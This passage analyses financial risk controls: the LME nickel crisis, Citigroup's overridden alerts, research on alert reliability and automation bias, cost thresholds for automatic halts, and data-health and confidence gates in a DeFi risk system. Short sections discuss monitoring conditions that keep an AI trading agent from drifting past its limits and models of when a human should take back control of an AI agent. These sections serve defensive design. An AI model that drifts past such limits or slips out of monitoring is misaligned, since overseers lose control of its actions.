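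By 6:08 the price was $101,365. A board member had woken at about 5:30 and seen the rise on a phone app. The LME suspended the market at 8:15 and later cancelled $13.4 billion of trades. If it had demanded collateral at that morning's prices, members would have owed nearly $20 billion, and several would probably have defaulted. Senior managers didn't find out that the bands had been off until about a day later.

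The Hong Kong team saw nothing unusual in suspending the bands, which was an established practice, although no written policy mentioned it. The team's training covered technical faults and market abuse, but nobody had taught it that extreme volatility could itself be a sign of a disorderly market. It believed its main job was to let genuine trades through, and one member told the FCA that the price was "decided by the market, decided by the traders".

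Authority was also badly divided. The team on duty, usually two people, could switch off the market's automatic protection without asking senior managers, but only senior managers could take the stronger step of suspending the market.

It's less clear how much harm the bands would have prevented. At $6,000 an hour, the static band would have limited the price rise to about $8,000 in the 79 minutes after the suspension. The price rose by more than $41,000 in that time. The slower rise would have given managers more time, but the FCA found that the largest cause of the volatility was positions outside the exchange, which the LME couldn't see. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) points out that the regulator did not need to decide whether working bands would have been enough. In its statement in Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine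 against a recognised investment exchange*, the LME accepted that the price rose faster than it otherwise would have. It paid a fine of £9.2 million.

### How reliable an alert has to be

Most experiments on alerts come from aviation and military research. People in these settings can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, or to assume all is well because the machine has raised no alarm. Disuse is the tendency to ignore advice that would have helped.

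*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* tested people with a decision aid that was right 80% of the time. Their decisions were slower and less accurate when the aid was wrong than when it was right. The drop in accuracy was large, though its size differed between two genetic groups.

False alarms make people less likely to use a warning system. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that warns American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or unnecessary alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to add it to the main radar display but was concerned that the extra alerts would distract controllers.

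People also underuse good aids. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had help from a fairly sensitive detector that also gave a confidence level. They still performed poorly, close to what the researchers' least efficient models of combining a person's judgment with the detector's predicted.

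An alarm can be wrong so often that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon estimated that threshold in 2007 by pooling studies that tested people on a task with and without an imperfect aid. Participants could see the underlying data in both conditions, so the aid only added a judgment. They compared each aid's accuracy with its effect on performance and found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when fewer than about 70% of its judgments were correct. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75% and adds that people may keep relying on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

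Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more rigorously with 12 studies and estimated the cut-off at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a poor alarm can be worse than none, but the interval is too wide to set a precise cut-off.

The 70% figure is also easy to misapply in finance, because "correct" includes the times when the aid correctly gives no alert. Suppose software checks 10,000 orders, catches all 5 bad ones and raises 95 false alerts. It is 99% correct, yet 95 of the 100 alerts that reach the supervisor are false. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the air traffic tool, which passed the 65% mark when they counted all the times it correctly gave no alert and failed when they counted none of them. They also found no statistically reliable link between the share of alerts that were valid and people's performance.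 So a risk desk can't use the 70% figure to work out how many false alerts its staff will tolerate.

### Reminders compared with automatic orders

Some alerts fail even when the person notices and understands them and has full authority to act. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016) tested this in a laboratory in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value more readily than those that have lost it. A take-gain order, the counterpart of a stop-loss, sells automatically when the price rises to a level the investor has chosen.

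The experiment had 72 participants, recruited from students at a German university. Each could trade six artificial assets for 30 rounds after an initial chance to buy. In each round an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%, and each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%. Participants knew how the prices moved but not the chances. The researchers compared three conditions:

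- Participants could only buy and sell by hand.
- Participants also chose an upper and a lower price for each asset when they bought it, and the software sold the asset if it reached either one.
- Participants chose the same two prices, but the software only told them when an asset had reached one, and they had to decide whether to sell.

People in the conditions with price limits could change the limits in any round, or opt out by entering prices the asset would never reach. The disposition effect in the table is the share of opportunities to sell at a gain that people took, minus the same share for opportunities to sell at a loss.

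| | By hand only | Reminder | Automatic sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains taken | 14.1% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Losses taken | 5.9% | 5.0% | 25.2% |
| Disposition effect | 0.082 | 0.088 | −0.106 |

People sold losing assets about four times as often with automatic orders. The reminder made no significant difference. People in the reminder group chose price limits similar to those of the automatic group, received a message when a price reached one, and had no deadline for deciding, but they didn't carry out their plans. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that the automatic order worked because it let people commit to taking a loss before it happened.

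This experiment comes close to directly comparing an alert with an intervention, and the difference is large. But it was small, with 22 people per condition in the main results, and the researchers ran the reminder condition in a separate session. Seven of the 22 people in the automatic group set no price limits, and their average disposition effect was also negative, at −0.078. This suggests that automatic selling may not explain the whole difference, although seven people were too few to distinguish their result from that of the group trading by hand.

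The experiment also made selling losers a good idea, because an asset that had fallen was more likely to have poor odds. But a real stop-loss can sell just before the price recovers. The participants were also deciding about their own losses, and a supervisor who had no part in the original purchase may find it easier to sell, though the experiment didn't test that.

Automatic orders can carry the same bias if people set them badly. De Winne, Palan and Luong (2020), in *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, found that investors with a losing position were more likely to place sell orders at or above the price they had paid. These orders execute automatically, but only if the loss disappears. A firm that wants a stop-loss to overcome reluctance to sell at a loss should set the level before there is a loss, and preferably have someone other than the trader choose it.

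### What better alerts can repair

Many of these failures have fairly simple remedies. After the 2018 incident, Citigroup planned to rank its alerts by the value of the orders and to consider which ones staff had to resolve before the closing auction. It also told the PRA that traders would need a senior manager's approval for orders with no price limit. If the LME had told its staff to phone a manager if nickel rose by another 10%, they would have woken somebody about two hours before the team suspended the bands.

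Fewer warnings would help too. The 711 warnings at Citigroup all came from one mistake, and a single line comparing the basket's total value with the $100 million limit would have been more useful than the whole list. The FCA criticised the pop-up because traders could override it without scrolling down, but if they had been forced to scroll through the other 693 lines, they might well have learned to do so quickly, without reading them.

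But a clear message is not always enough. The final pop-up showed the trader a single total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader still clicked OK, perhaps because the earlier check had seemed to confirm the right number.

A second approver would not have done that earlier check, so they would have had less reason to expect that the order was fine. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* provides some experimental support for using one, since it found that pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than a person with an automated aid. In a trading firm, though, an approver who receives hundreds of requests a day could also start clicking through them, so a second approval probably works best for rare and very large orders.

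Firms can also track which warnings people override. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that managers in its European share-trading business weren't monitoring overrides. If traders override a warning 99 times out of 100, either its threshold is wrong or they have stopped reading it, and the firm needs to find out which.

People also notice problems that no working rule covers. The Citigroup trader saw an exposure with the wrong sign. The exchange spotted a flood of orders after Citigroup's own check had stopped working. Zhang's operator found that four stop-losses were inactive although every screen looked normal. In each case, someone outside the failed control compared what was happening with what should have happened. A fixed limit can make that comparison only for faults its designer anticipated.

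The LME's Hong Kong team also noticed the big price move. On the morning of 7 March, after the Shanghai exchange had halted its own nickel trading, the team asked staff in London whether the move called for a circuit breaker. They replied that the LME didn't use them. By the time nickel trading resumed on 16 March, the LME had introduced a daily price limit of 15%.

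## How to choose between an alert and an automatic action

When the LME introduced its daily price limit, it moved a decision from its staff to software. Anyone considering such a change has to weigh the cost of stopping something harmless against the loss from letting something harmful continue, and that loss often grows while a person decides.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a case needs an intervention, C the cost of a false intervention and L the loss from failing to intervene when necessary. Intervening is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Intervening is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

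p > C ÷ (C + L)

Elkan set out this threshold for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

Suppose that halting a sound trading algorithm costs a firm $50,000 in missed trades, while leaving a faulty one running costs $950,000. The threshold for halting is then a fault probability of $50,000 ÷ ($50,000 + $950,000), or 5%. If the firm makes 20 halts at exactly that probability, on average one saves $950,000 and the other 19 cost a total of $950,000. The firm therefore breaks even at the threshold, even though 19 of every 20 halts are unnecessary.

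If a system halts every algorithm that is more than 5% likely to be faulty, about 95% of the halts closest to that threshold will be false. The system will also halt algorithms that are 30% or 80% likely to be faulty, so the share of false halts overall should be below 95%. If 95% of all halts are false, the halts have saved nothing in total, and the firm should probably raise the threshold.

The rule assumes that p is accurate and that a halt prevents the whole loss. If the software estimates 5% and the true probability is 1%, each halt loses $40,000 on average. If a halt prevents only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 9.5%. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026), a paper on computing capacity, includes a similar rule based on avoidable loss. An earlier warning lowers the threshold only if it lets the operator avoid more of the loss.

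The rule also gives every dollar the same weight and treats each decision as separate. A firm that would go bankrupt from a $950,000 loss should act at a probability below 5%. If a broker's customers would leave after a third false halt, the broker should also count the lost business as a cost of false halts.

### Pausing while a person decides

Now suppose that the faulty algorithm loses $95,000 a minute for ten minutes, until a broker's limit stops it. The full loss is still $950,000. A person takes four minutes to review an alert and, for the moment, always judges correctly. The firm has three possible designs:

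- Act now: the software shuts the algorithm down for the day, which costs $50,000 if it was sound.
- Alert and wait: the algorithm keeps trading until the person decides, and loses $380,000 if it is faulty.
- Pause, then confirm: the software stops the algorithm at once, and the person either confirms the stop or releases the algorithm. Pausing a sound algorithm costs $2,000 a minute, or $8,000 in total.

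| Expected cost | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $9,500 | $47,500 | $190,000 |
| Act now | $49,500 | $47,500 | $40,000 |
| Alert and wait | $3,800 | $19,000 | $76,000 |
| Pause, then confirm | $7,920 | $7,600 | $6,400 |

When the probability of a fault, p, is at the 5% threshold, an immediate shutdown and doing nothing cost the same, but alerting a reviewer costs less than either. With a reviewer available, an immediate shutdown is better than an alert only when p is above about 12%. Pausing is better than both, except when a fault is so unlikely that four minutes of missed trading costs more than the risk it avoids.

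Reviewers make mistakes, as the Citigroup trader did by overriding the warnings. If a reviewer releases one in ten faulty algorithms, and each one released loses the full $950,000, an alert is the cheapest design when p, the probability that the algorithm is faulty, is below about 2.3%. A pause is cheapest between 2.3% and 31%. Above 31%, an immediate shutdown is cheapest because the reviewer's mistakes would cost more on average than the false shutdowns that review prevents.

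Pausing works because it makes a false intervention less harmful. *RESCUE* (2026) provides some evidence for this from robotics. In its two main tests, which used capable robot-control models, no alarm system clearly had a lower cost than ignoring every alarm. But when an alarm triggered a scripted recovery instead of a full stop and reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4.

Like cancel-on-disconnect, a pause can add risk by stopping an order that would have offset another position. The firm also needs a rule for when nobody responds, because a 25-minute pause costs as much as a shutdown. Soft blocks are a simple form of pause-then-confirm, but the person confirming is usually the trader who entered the order, who may repeat the mistake.

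### Whether there is time to react

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a condition for when monitoring can keep an AI agent within its limits:

expected detection delay + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is how long a fault takes to push an agent past a limit. It equals the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, give the example of a trading agent whose leverage (its borrowing relative to its own capital) is 2 units below its limit. If a fault raises leverage by 0.1 units a second, the escape time is 20 seconds.

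The software checks the agent every 0.1 seconds. Because each reading is noisy, it needs about 35 readings to detect the fault while keeping false alarms rare, so detection takes about 3.5 seconds. Cutting off the agent takes another 0.05 seconds, which leaves plenty of time. If the software checked every 30 seconds instead, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

Reducing false alarms slows detection. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, tightening the false-alarm setting from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the detection delay to about 7 seconds.

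Human review adds to the reaction time. In this example the person would have about 16 seconds, far less than the four minutes assumed earlier. The firm could allow four minutes for review by limiting how fast the agent can add to its position, but it would have to slow the drift to about a twelfth of its speed. Citigroup's trader had time to cancel because the algorithm spread its orders over the day. At Knight, which lost about $10 million a minute, a person could not have reacted before the position passed its limit.

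Meeting the condition narrowly isn't enough, because the condition uses average times and ignores random movements. When the delay equals the escape time, there is at least an even chance that the agent has already crossed the limit. Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas against simulations, but they used illustrative numbers that were not calibrated to market data.

They also treat some events, including an executed trade, as instantaneous and irreversible. No monitor can react partway through such an event, so faster monitoring doesn't make it less likely. A firm has to prevent it in advance, with either a hard limit on orders or a delay before an order becomes final, such as a confirmation step. This supports pausing large orders before they trade. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that trades are irreversible, and real trades are less final. A firm can usually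 resell shares it bought by mistake, often at a loss.

### Whether the action can be undone, and who pays

An intervention can also be irreversible. A trader can resend a blocked order within seconds, but if a lending protocol sells a borrower's collateral, the borrower may have to pay much more to buy it back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automating low-risk, reversible actions and having people review irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones. By that standard, blocking orders is more suitable for automation than selling collateral.

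The threshold also depends on who pays for each mistake. Suppose a trading desk pays the full $50,000 cost of a false halt but only a fifth of the $950,000 loss, with other parts of the firm paying the rest. The desk's threshold is about 21%, so it will leave running many algorithms that the firm as a whole would want to stop. A broker may have the opposite incentive. If a false halt costs the broker $5,000 in commission and its customer the other $45,000, while the broker bears the full loss from a fault, the broker's threshold is about 0.5%.

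The same problem arises between firms. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, when a failure can spread, each institution spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm to other institutions. This is a reason for regulators or exchanges to set minimum controls, as many already do.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer who averages four minutes per alert can handle at most 15 an hour, but delays become long well before that limit. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from alert to decision of 12 minutes at 10 alerts an hour, 20 minutes at 12 and an hour at 14. At 15 or more, the queue keeps growing.

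At 12 alerts an hour, the faulty algorithm in the earlier example would typically lose the full $950,000 before the reviewer decided. Pausing a sound algorithm would cost $40,000, nearly as much as shutting it down for the day. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) argues that human review is ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action. The remedies are to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, use a hard block or refuse the action by default.

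Firms could also vary what they send to reviewers. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model software that either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. Each case it passes on delays all those behind it, so the software should pass on fewer as the queue lengthens, but it should pass on more when its own judgments become less reliable. These aims conflict in a crisis, and they prove that beyond a certain load no policy can maintain safety without the queue growing forever. Their results are purely theoretical, but the problem is realistic because volatile markets can produce many alerts at once and make forecasts worse.

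Reviewers may check less when they have a queue. The model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that busy reviewers leave more AI outputs unchecked, though they leave fewer unchecked when a missed error would be expensive. To test for this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Even a reviewer with plenty of time helps only by making better decisions than the software. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* provides a way to compare them, using how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what those mistakes cost and how common failures are. Suppose that 5% of the algorithms under suspicion are faulty:

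- The software misses 10% of the faulty algorithms and stops 20% of the sound ones. Its mistakes cost $14,250 per case on average.
- The person misses only 5% and wrongly stops 2%, so the person's mistakes cost $3,325. But if the algorithm trades during the four-minute review, the delay adds $18,050.

The person is more accurate but costs more overall, at $21,375 per case. The person would be the better choice if the review took less than about 2.4 minutes. The person's accuracy would probably come from information that isn't in the software, such as that a client had phoned ahead about an unusually large order. A reviewer who sees only the number and limit that the software uses adds little besides delay.

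Automation can also go wrong by dismissing alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a computer-security simulation based on a language model's verdicts on 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When software isolated suspects automatically once the model's confidence in an attack reached 80%, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, and 2 of the 16 isolations a day were wrong. But only 17 attacks were contained, because the software also closed every alert the model classified as harmless, and some of those were real attacks. A trading firm can automate its blocks without letting the software close alerts without human review, although its staff would then have more alerts to review. In the simulation, automation cut the number of reviews from 76 a day to 6.

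### When many firms act at once

Suppose each of 100 firms wrongly halts its trading on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about one firm stops on a typical day, with little effect on the market. But if all 100 use the same price feed and it fails on 1% of days, they all stop together. Each firm's rate of false halts is the same in both cases, so a firm can't tell them apart from its own record alone.

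Adding monitors helps less when they rely on the same data. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten monitors cuts the error variance by only 45%, and no number of monitors can cut it by more than half. A firm would gain more by adding a monitor with a different data source than by adding another copy of one it already has.

Automatic selling is especially risky when firms share a trigger, because each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. Blocking new orders doesn't push the price down in this way, but if market makers stop together, other traders may find nobody to trade with. A control that costs one firm little can therefore cause large losses when every firm uses it, and C should include those losses.

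### Two models of human oversight

The cost threshold treats each case separately, but errors may come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent whose errors make further errors more likely, for instance because it builds on a false claim it made earlier. The error rate jumps after each error and then falls back toward normal. If the normal rate is 0.1 errors an hour and each error adds 0.4, an increase that halves every hour, the rate is 0.5 just after an isolated error and 0.3 an hour later.

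In this model, a supervisor chooses how much to check the AI's work and how urgently to switch between human and AI control. Human control costs more than AI control, and each switch adds a cost, but checking makes an error less likely to lead to others. A program trained in simulation found a policy that did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout.

The right amount of human control varied widely with the model's assumptions. In simulations that began under AI control, the human was in charge 46% of the time in the main case, 0.9% when clustering was half as strong and 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. To use the model, a firm would need good estimates of both the strength of clustering and the fixed cost of human control.

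Yan and colleagues tested one part of the model on real records from AI agents doing coding and other multi-step tasks. Knowing about past errors improved predictions of later ones. They tested the control policy only in simulation and used no market data. They also assume that the supervisor sees each incident immediately and that a switch happens after a random delay, so they say the model isn't suitable for emergency stops. The most useful lesson for a trading firm is that a recent run of faults is a reason to call in a person sooner, even if the latest readings look normal.

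Srivastava and Sah's framework, which produced the Knight estimate mentioned earlier, is simpler. They divide risk into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm

In one paper's invented example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% of its decisions involve a failure, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss is $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers stop 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the lender still saves $950,000 a month.

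In this framework, a system's level of automation is the highest of three scores: how much it decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. A system that requires a person's approval therefore doesn't score low if its failures go unnoticed. Adding an automatic kill switch can lower the score because it makes failures easier to stop.

The framework assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, and that a failure causes harm only if the system acts on it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the first assumption may not hold for Knight, where high automation may have discouraged testing. The formula also leaves out false interventions, which is a more serious problem for choosing risk controls. If the lender's reviewers also rejected 5% of the 970 sound applications, each worth $3,000 in profit, the lender would lose about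 $145,000 a month that the formula doesn't count. Srivastava and Sah haven't tested the framework on market data or any other incident data, and they estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents.

### Which controls to automate

Controls that block new orders, such as caps on order size, order value and total position, are good candidates for automation. Losses can grow too fast for a person to stop, and if a control blocks a genuine order, the trader can resend it once someone has approved it. The strongest candidate is a cap on total exposure, which would have limited Knight Capital's loss.

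Pause-then-confirm is better when software can detect unusual activity but cannot determine whether it is wrong, such as when an algorithm trades ten times its normal volume or a desk sends a far larger basket than usual. It works only if a reviewer with some independent knowledge can respond before the pause becomes expensive.

People should keep decisions that can wait and that depend on context, such as changing a limit, choosing how to repair faulty software, or acting on a forecast like the weekly ones from DeXposure-Claw. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sensible test for moving any of these decisions to software. A system should gain autonomy only when it has a measurable warning signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for problems. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test whether it prevents losses.

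Liquidating a loan's collateral is hard to reverse and can set off other sales, which favours human review. But waiting in a falling market may leave the loan worth more than its collateral, which favours automatic action. Pausing doesn't solve the problem, because the collateral's price can keep falling while the loan is on hold.

Market-wide halts are also difficult because most of the costs fall on traders whose positions the exchange can't fully see, so it can only guess at C and L. With C at $50,000, the threshold drops from 33% to 0.5% if L is $10 million rather than $100,000. The exchange must also estimate p, and in an unprecedented market such as nickel in March 2022, it has few past cases to base the estimate on.

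## Checks on data and confidence before the system acts

An exchange's estimate of the chance of a disorderly market will be less accurate if its prices are an hour old. Designers therefore add two kinds of check before the system acts on an estimate. A data-health check tests whether the inputs are fresh, complete and consistent enough to act on. A confidence gate blocks stronger actions when the estimate is too uncertain.

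A system needs checks on both data and confidence, because bad data can make an estimate look more certain. Suppose software judges the risk of a position by how much the price has moved over the past hour. If the price feed freezes, the measured movement shrinks to zero over the next hour. The software then rates the position as almost riskless, with hardly any spread in its estimates, and a check on confidence alone would let it raise the position limit. A check on the data's age could catch the fault within minutes.

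### Four faults and how to test for them

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A feed repeats its last price after losing its connection | Compare the price's age with a maximum |
| Missing data | Five lending protocols send no figures | Measure how much is missing, by number and by value |
| Inconsistent data | A basket's stated value differs from its units times the price | Recalculate one figure from the others, or compare a second source |
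| Structural change | A stock splits ten for one | Compare the pattern of the data with its recent history |

The right maximum age for data depends on how the source publishes it. Chainlink runs oracles, which are services that supply prices or risk parameters to programs on a blockchain. The page for one of its feeds, *wstETH-stETH Exchange Rate*, lists a deviation threshold and a heartbeat. Such a feed sends a new value when the rate moves by more than the threshold or when the heartbeat period ends. With a threshold of 0.5% and a heartbeat of one hour, a 50-minute-old price is acceptable, because the feed would have updated if the rate had moved by more than 0.5%. If the price is 70 minutes old, something is broken, even if the price is right. A fixed ten-minute limit would stop the system whenever the market was quiet.

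Software also has to measure a price's age from the time the source recorded it. If a relay resends the same old price every second, each message looks new when it arrives.

Missing data can do more harm when software fills the gap. Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with −1, and a blank field would have been safer. Counting missing reports can also mislead. If 95 of 100 lending protocols report but the other five hold 60% of the exposure, the data are 95% complete by number but 40% complete by value.

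Inconsistent values can each look reasonable alone. The Nvidia cap of 12 in Zhang's trading agent made sense as a percentage, but the weights were recorded as decimals. A test that every cap lies between 0 and 1 would have found the error. A disagreement between two sources is harder to resolve. If two price feeds differ by 5%, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A third feed can settle which is wrong only if it doesn't get its price from one of the other two.

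A system can misinterpret correct data after a structural change. In a ten-for-one stock split, for example, the share price drops from $1,000 to $100 without anyone losing money. But a program that compares today's price with last month's will report a 90% crash, and an order limit of 500 shares will allow $50,000 of stock instead of $500,000.

Tests for structural change can't distinguish bad data from a real crisis on their own, because both depart from past patterns. When the stablecoin Terra and its sister token Luna collapsed in May 2022, $40 billion disappeared in under 48 hours. A rule that treats every sudden jump as bad data would have kept a risk system from responding that week. It's better for a jump to trigger a second test, such as whether an independent source shows the same move. Until the result is in, the system can hold back any actions it couldn't undo.

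### From forecast to ticket in DeXposure-Claw

DeXposure-Claw, the weekly system that advises on risk in decentralised finance, has both a data-health check and a confidence gate. Shu and colleagues give formulas for both that are specific enough to test by hand. The gates come at the end of a longer process:

1. For each horizon (1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks), the forecasting model estimates how likely each link between two protocols is and how large the exposure will be. The software draws 50 simulated networks from these estimates to measure their uncertainty.
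2. It calculates the five alert statistics on the forecast network (the importance of the most central protocol, the concentration of exposure, the density of links and two measures of inequality between protocols) and compares each with its average over the previous 42 weeks.
3. It runs the stress scenarios. In one, the protocol with the most exposure fails completely. In others, all stablecoins lose half their value or all lending protocols lose 30%.
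4. The language model gives each protocol it considers risky a score from 0 to 1 and drafts the tickets. Its prompt allows Recommend-Reduce only at a score of 0.75 or more, and Contingency only at 0.90 or more.
5. The gates decide whether tickets with those two labels may go out.

The alert threshold of two standard deviations is loose. Five statistics at four horizons make 20 comparisons a week. If the statistics were normally distributed, each comparison would raise an alert by chance about 4.6% of the time, so the supervisor could expect nearly one chance alert a week. The extra horizons may also add less information than they seem to. In three past crises, using all four horizons instead of one raised the number of alerts about fourfold without changing their precision, as would happen if the horizons gave mostly the same information.

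At every forecast horizon, a simple baseline that assumed the network would stay the same ranked the protocols slightly better than the forecasting model did. The model's advantage was in predicting the direction of change, which the baseline can't do.

In one ticket, from the week of 24 March 2025, the forecast gave a protocol $9.35 billion of exposure. In the scenario where that protocol failed, the network lost 18.67% of its total exposure and 84 protocols were in distress. The language model scored the protocol 0.88 and recommended reducing exposure to it and two others. Using only the current network, the same model had scored it 0.62 and suggested only an investigation. The recommendation turned out well, since all three protocols were among the 5% that lost the most exposure over the next four weeks.

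A weekly snapshot can also pass every test on Monday and be useless by Wednesday if a token collapses in between, and no health score would reveal this. Shu and colleagues did find that a simple monitor of each protocol's total exposure changed direction four or five weeks before the Terra collapse and two later crises. But they chose those periods because a crisis followed, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same signal appears when no crisis follows.

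### The data-health score

The software scores the data from 0 to 1 on freshness, missing values, topology (the pattern of links) and discontinuity (sudden jumps). It then takes the mean:

data health = (freshness + missing values + topology + discontinuity) ÷ 4

Below 0.7 the system enters safe mode.

A mean lets good scores hide a bad one. The following scores are invented, but the arithmetic uses the published formula.

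| Freshness | Missing values | Topology | Discontinuity | Mean | Safe mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | No |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Yes |

A complete failure on one score, such as data freshness, cannot close this gate if the other three scores are perfect, so the system may still recommend strong action. Four mediocre scores, however, will stop it from doing so.

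Shu and colleagues tested a case that looks much like this one. They damaged the data for 29 test weeks in four ways, with the confidence gate off, and also tried a stricter threshold of 0.85.

| Damage | Average health score | Safe mode at 0.70 | Safe mode at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of links and protocol data masked | 0.587 | Every week | Every week |
| 90% of links removed | 0.637 | Every week | Every week |
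| 90% of protocol data corrupted | 0.755 | Never | Every week |
| 80% of links and protocol data masked | 0.751 | Never | Every week |

When 90% of the data on individual protocols was corrupted, the gate stayed open and the system made the same five interventions (recommendations to a supervisor) as it did without the gate. A score of 0.755 means that the four checks added up to about 3.02, which could come from one almost complete failure and three perfect scores, or from other combinations. When 80% of both the links and the protocol data was masked, the system made 25 interventions with the gate on and 24 with it off.

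Raising the threshold to 0.85 would have dealt with all four cases, but one check could still score as low as 0.4 without closing the gate if the others were perfect. A higher threshold also means that ordinary imperfections close the gate more often. A more direct remedy is to set a minimum score for each check as well as a threshold for the mean. For example, the system might require a mean of at least 0.7 and no single score below 0.5. The gate would then close whenever any check failed completely or a general decline pulled the mean below 0.7.

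Some designs don't use a mean at all. Chainlink's *CRE Risk Router*, a hackathon project for trading agents in decentralised finance, runs each trade through eight checks in sequence, including checks for stale data and oracle health. The first failure blocks the trade. This prevents a good score from making up for a bad one, but false blocks add up. If each of eight independent checks wrongly fails 1% of sound trades, together they block about 7.7% of them. A designer should therefore let a check block an action on its own only if its failure makes the decision meaningless. For instance, a missing price makes it impossible to value collateral, but a missing industry category probably doesn't.

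### The confidence formula

The confidence gate starts from the data-health score and reduces it for uncertainty and distance:

confidence = data health × 1 ÷ (1 + variation) × 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + weeks ahead))

"Variation" is the spread of a statistic across the 50 simulated networks, divided by the statistic's mean and limited to the range 0 to 1. The system may issue its strongest tickets only if the average confidence of its current alerts is at least 0.6.

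In the best possible case, data health is 1 and all 50 simulations agree exactly, so variation is 0. The first two factors are then both 1, and only the horizon affects the result. The paper's formula uses "log" without a base, which in mathematics and most programming languages means the natural logarithm, but the table also gives the base-10 result. This calculation tests the formula and is not one of the paper's results.

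| Weeks ahead | Highest possible confidence, natural logarithm | Highest possible confidence, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.591 | 0.769 |
| 4 | 0.383 | 0.589 |
| 8 | 0.313 | 0.512 |
| 12 | 0.281 | 0.473 |

With natural logarithms, confidence can't exceed 0.591, so it never passes a gate at 0.6. With base-10 logarithms, it could pass if most of the alerts were for the one-week horizon, but one perfect alert at each of the four horizons would average only 0.585.

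In the simplest version of the system, fixed rules replace the language model. With both gates on, this version made no interventions on clean data. With the confidence gate off, it made some, and more than half were correct by the paper's standard, so the gate had blocked good recommendations along with bad ones. Shu and colleagues conclude that the gate "carries safety", but a gate that blocked every recommendation would produce the same results.

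The version with a language model is also supposed to have a confidence gate, yet it recommended interventions, including the ones on 24 March 2025. The formula with natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.6 would have blocked those tickets, so the formula, the threshold or the way the gate was connected must have been different. Only the released code can show which. The gate made little difference to the output. The gated version named an average of 6.3 protocols a week and the ungated one 6.5, and the measured difference in the quality of their tickets was within the noise.

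Two tests can find this kind of error in a gate. The first feeds the gate the best data and the most certain estimate possible, and checks that it opens. The second feeds it data with one serious fault at a time, and checks that it closes. DeXposure-Claw's confidence gate as printed fails the first test, and its data-health gate fails the second. Recording how often a gate changes state in use also helps, because a gate that has been open or shut for a whole year may be working perfectly or may be broken, and nobody would know which. At Citigroup, nobody noticed for four months that the check for duplicate orders was off.

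Even if the logarithm were corrected, averaging the alerts would let weak ones stop the system from acting on a strong one. An alert with a confidence of 0.9 alongside three at 0.4 gives a mean of 0.525, which is too low to open the gate. Adding a 12-week forecast would also make it harder to act on a one-week alert, although the danger next week hasn't changed. The system could avoid this by applying the gate to each recommendation separately, using only the alerts that support it.

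A confidence of 0.6 doesn't mean the alert has a 60% chance of being right, so a firm can't compare it with the cost threshold C ÷ (C + L). The variation term measures whether 50 simulations from one model give similar results, which can all be wrong. To turn the score into a probability, a firm would have to collect past alerts that scored about 0.6 and count how many proved correct. It would need many such alerts, because if 12 of 20 were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

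### Aave, 10 March 2026

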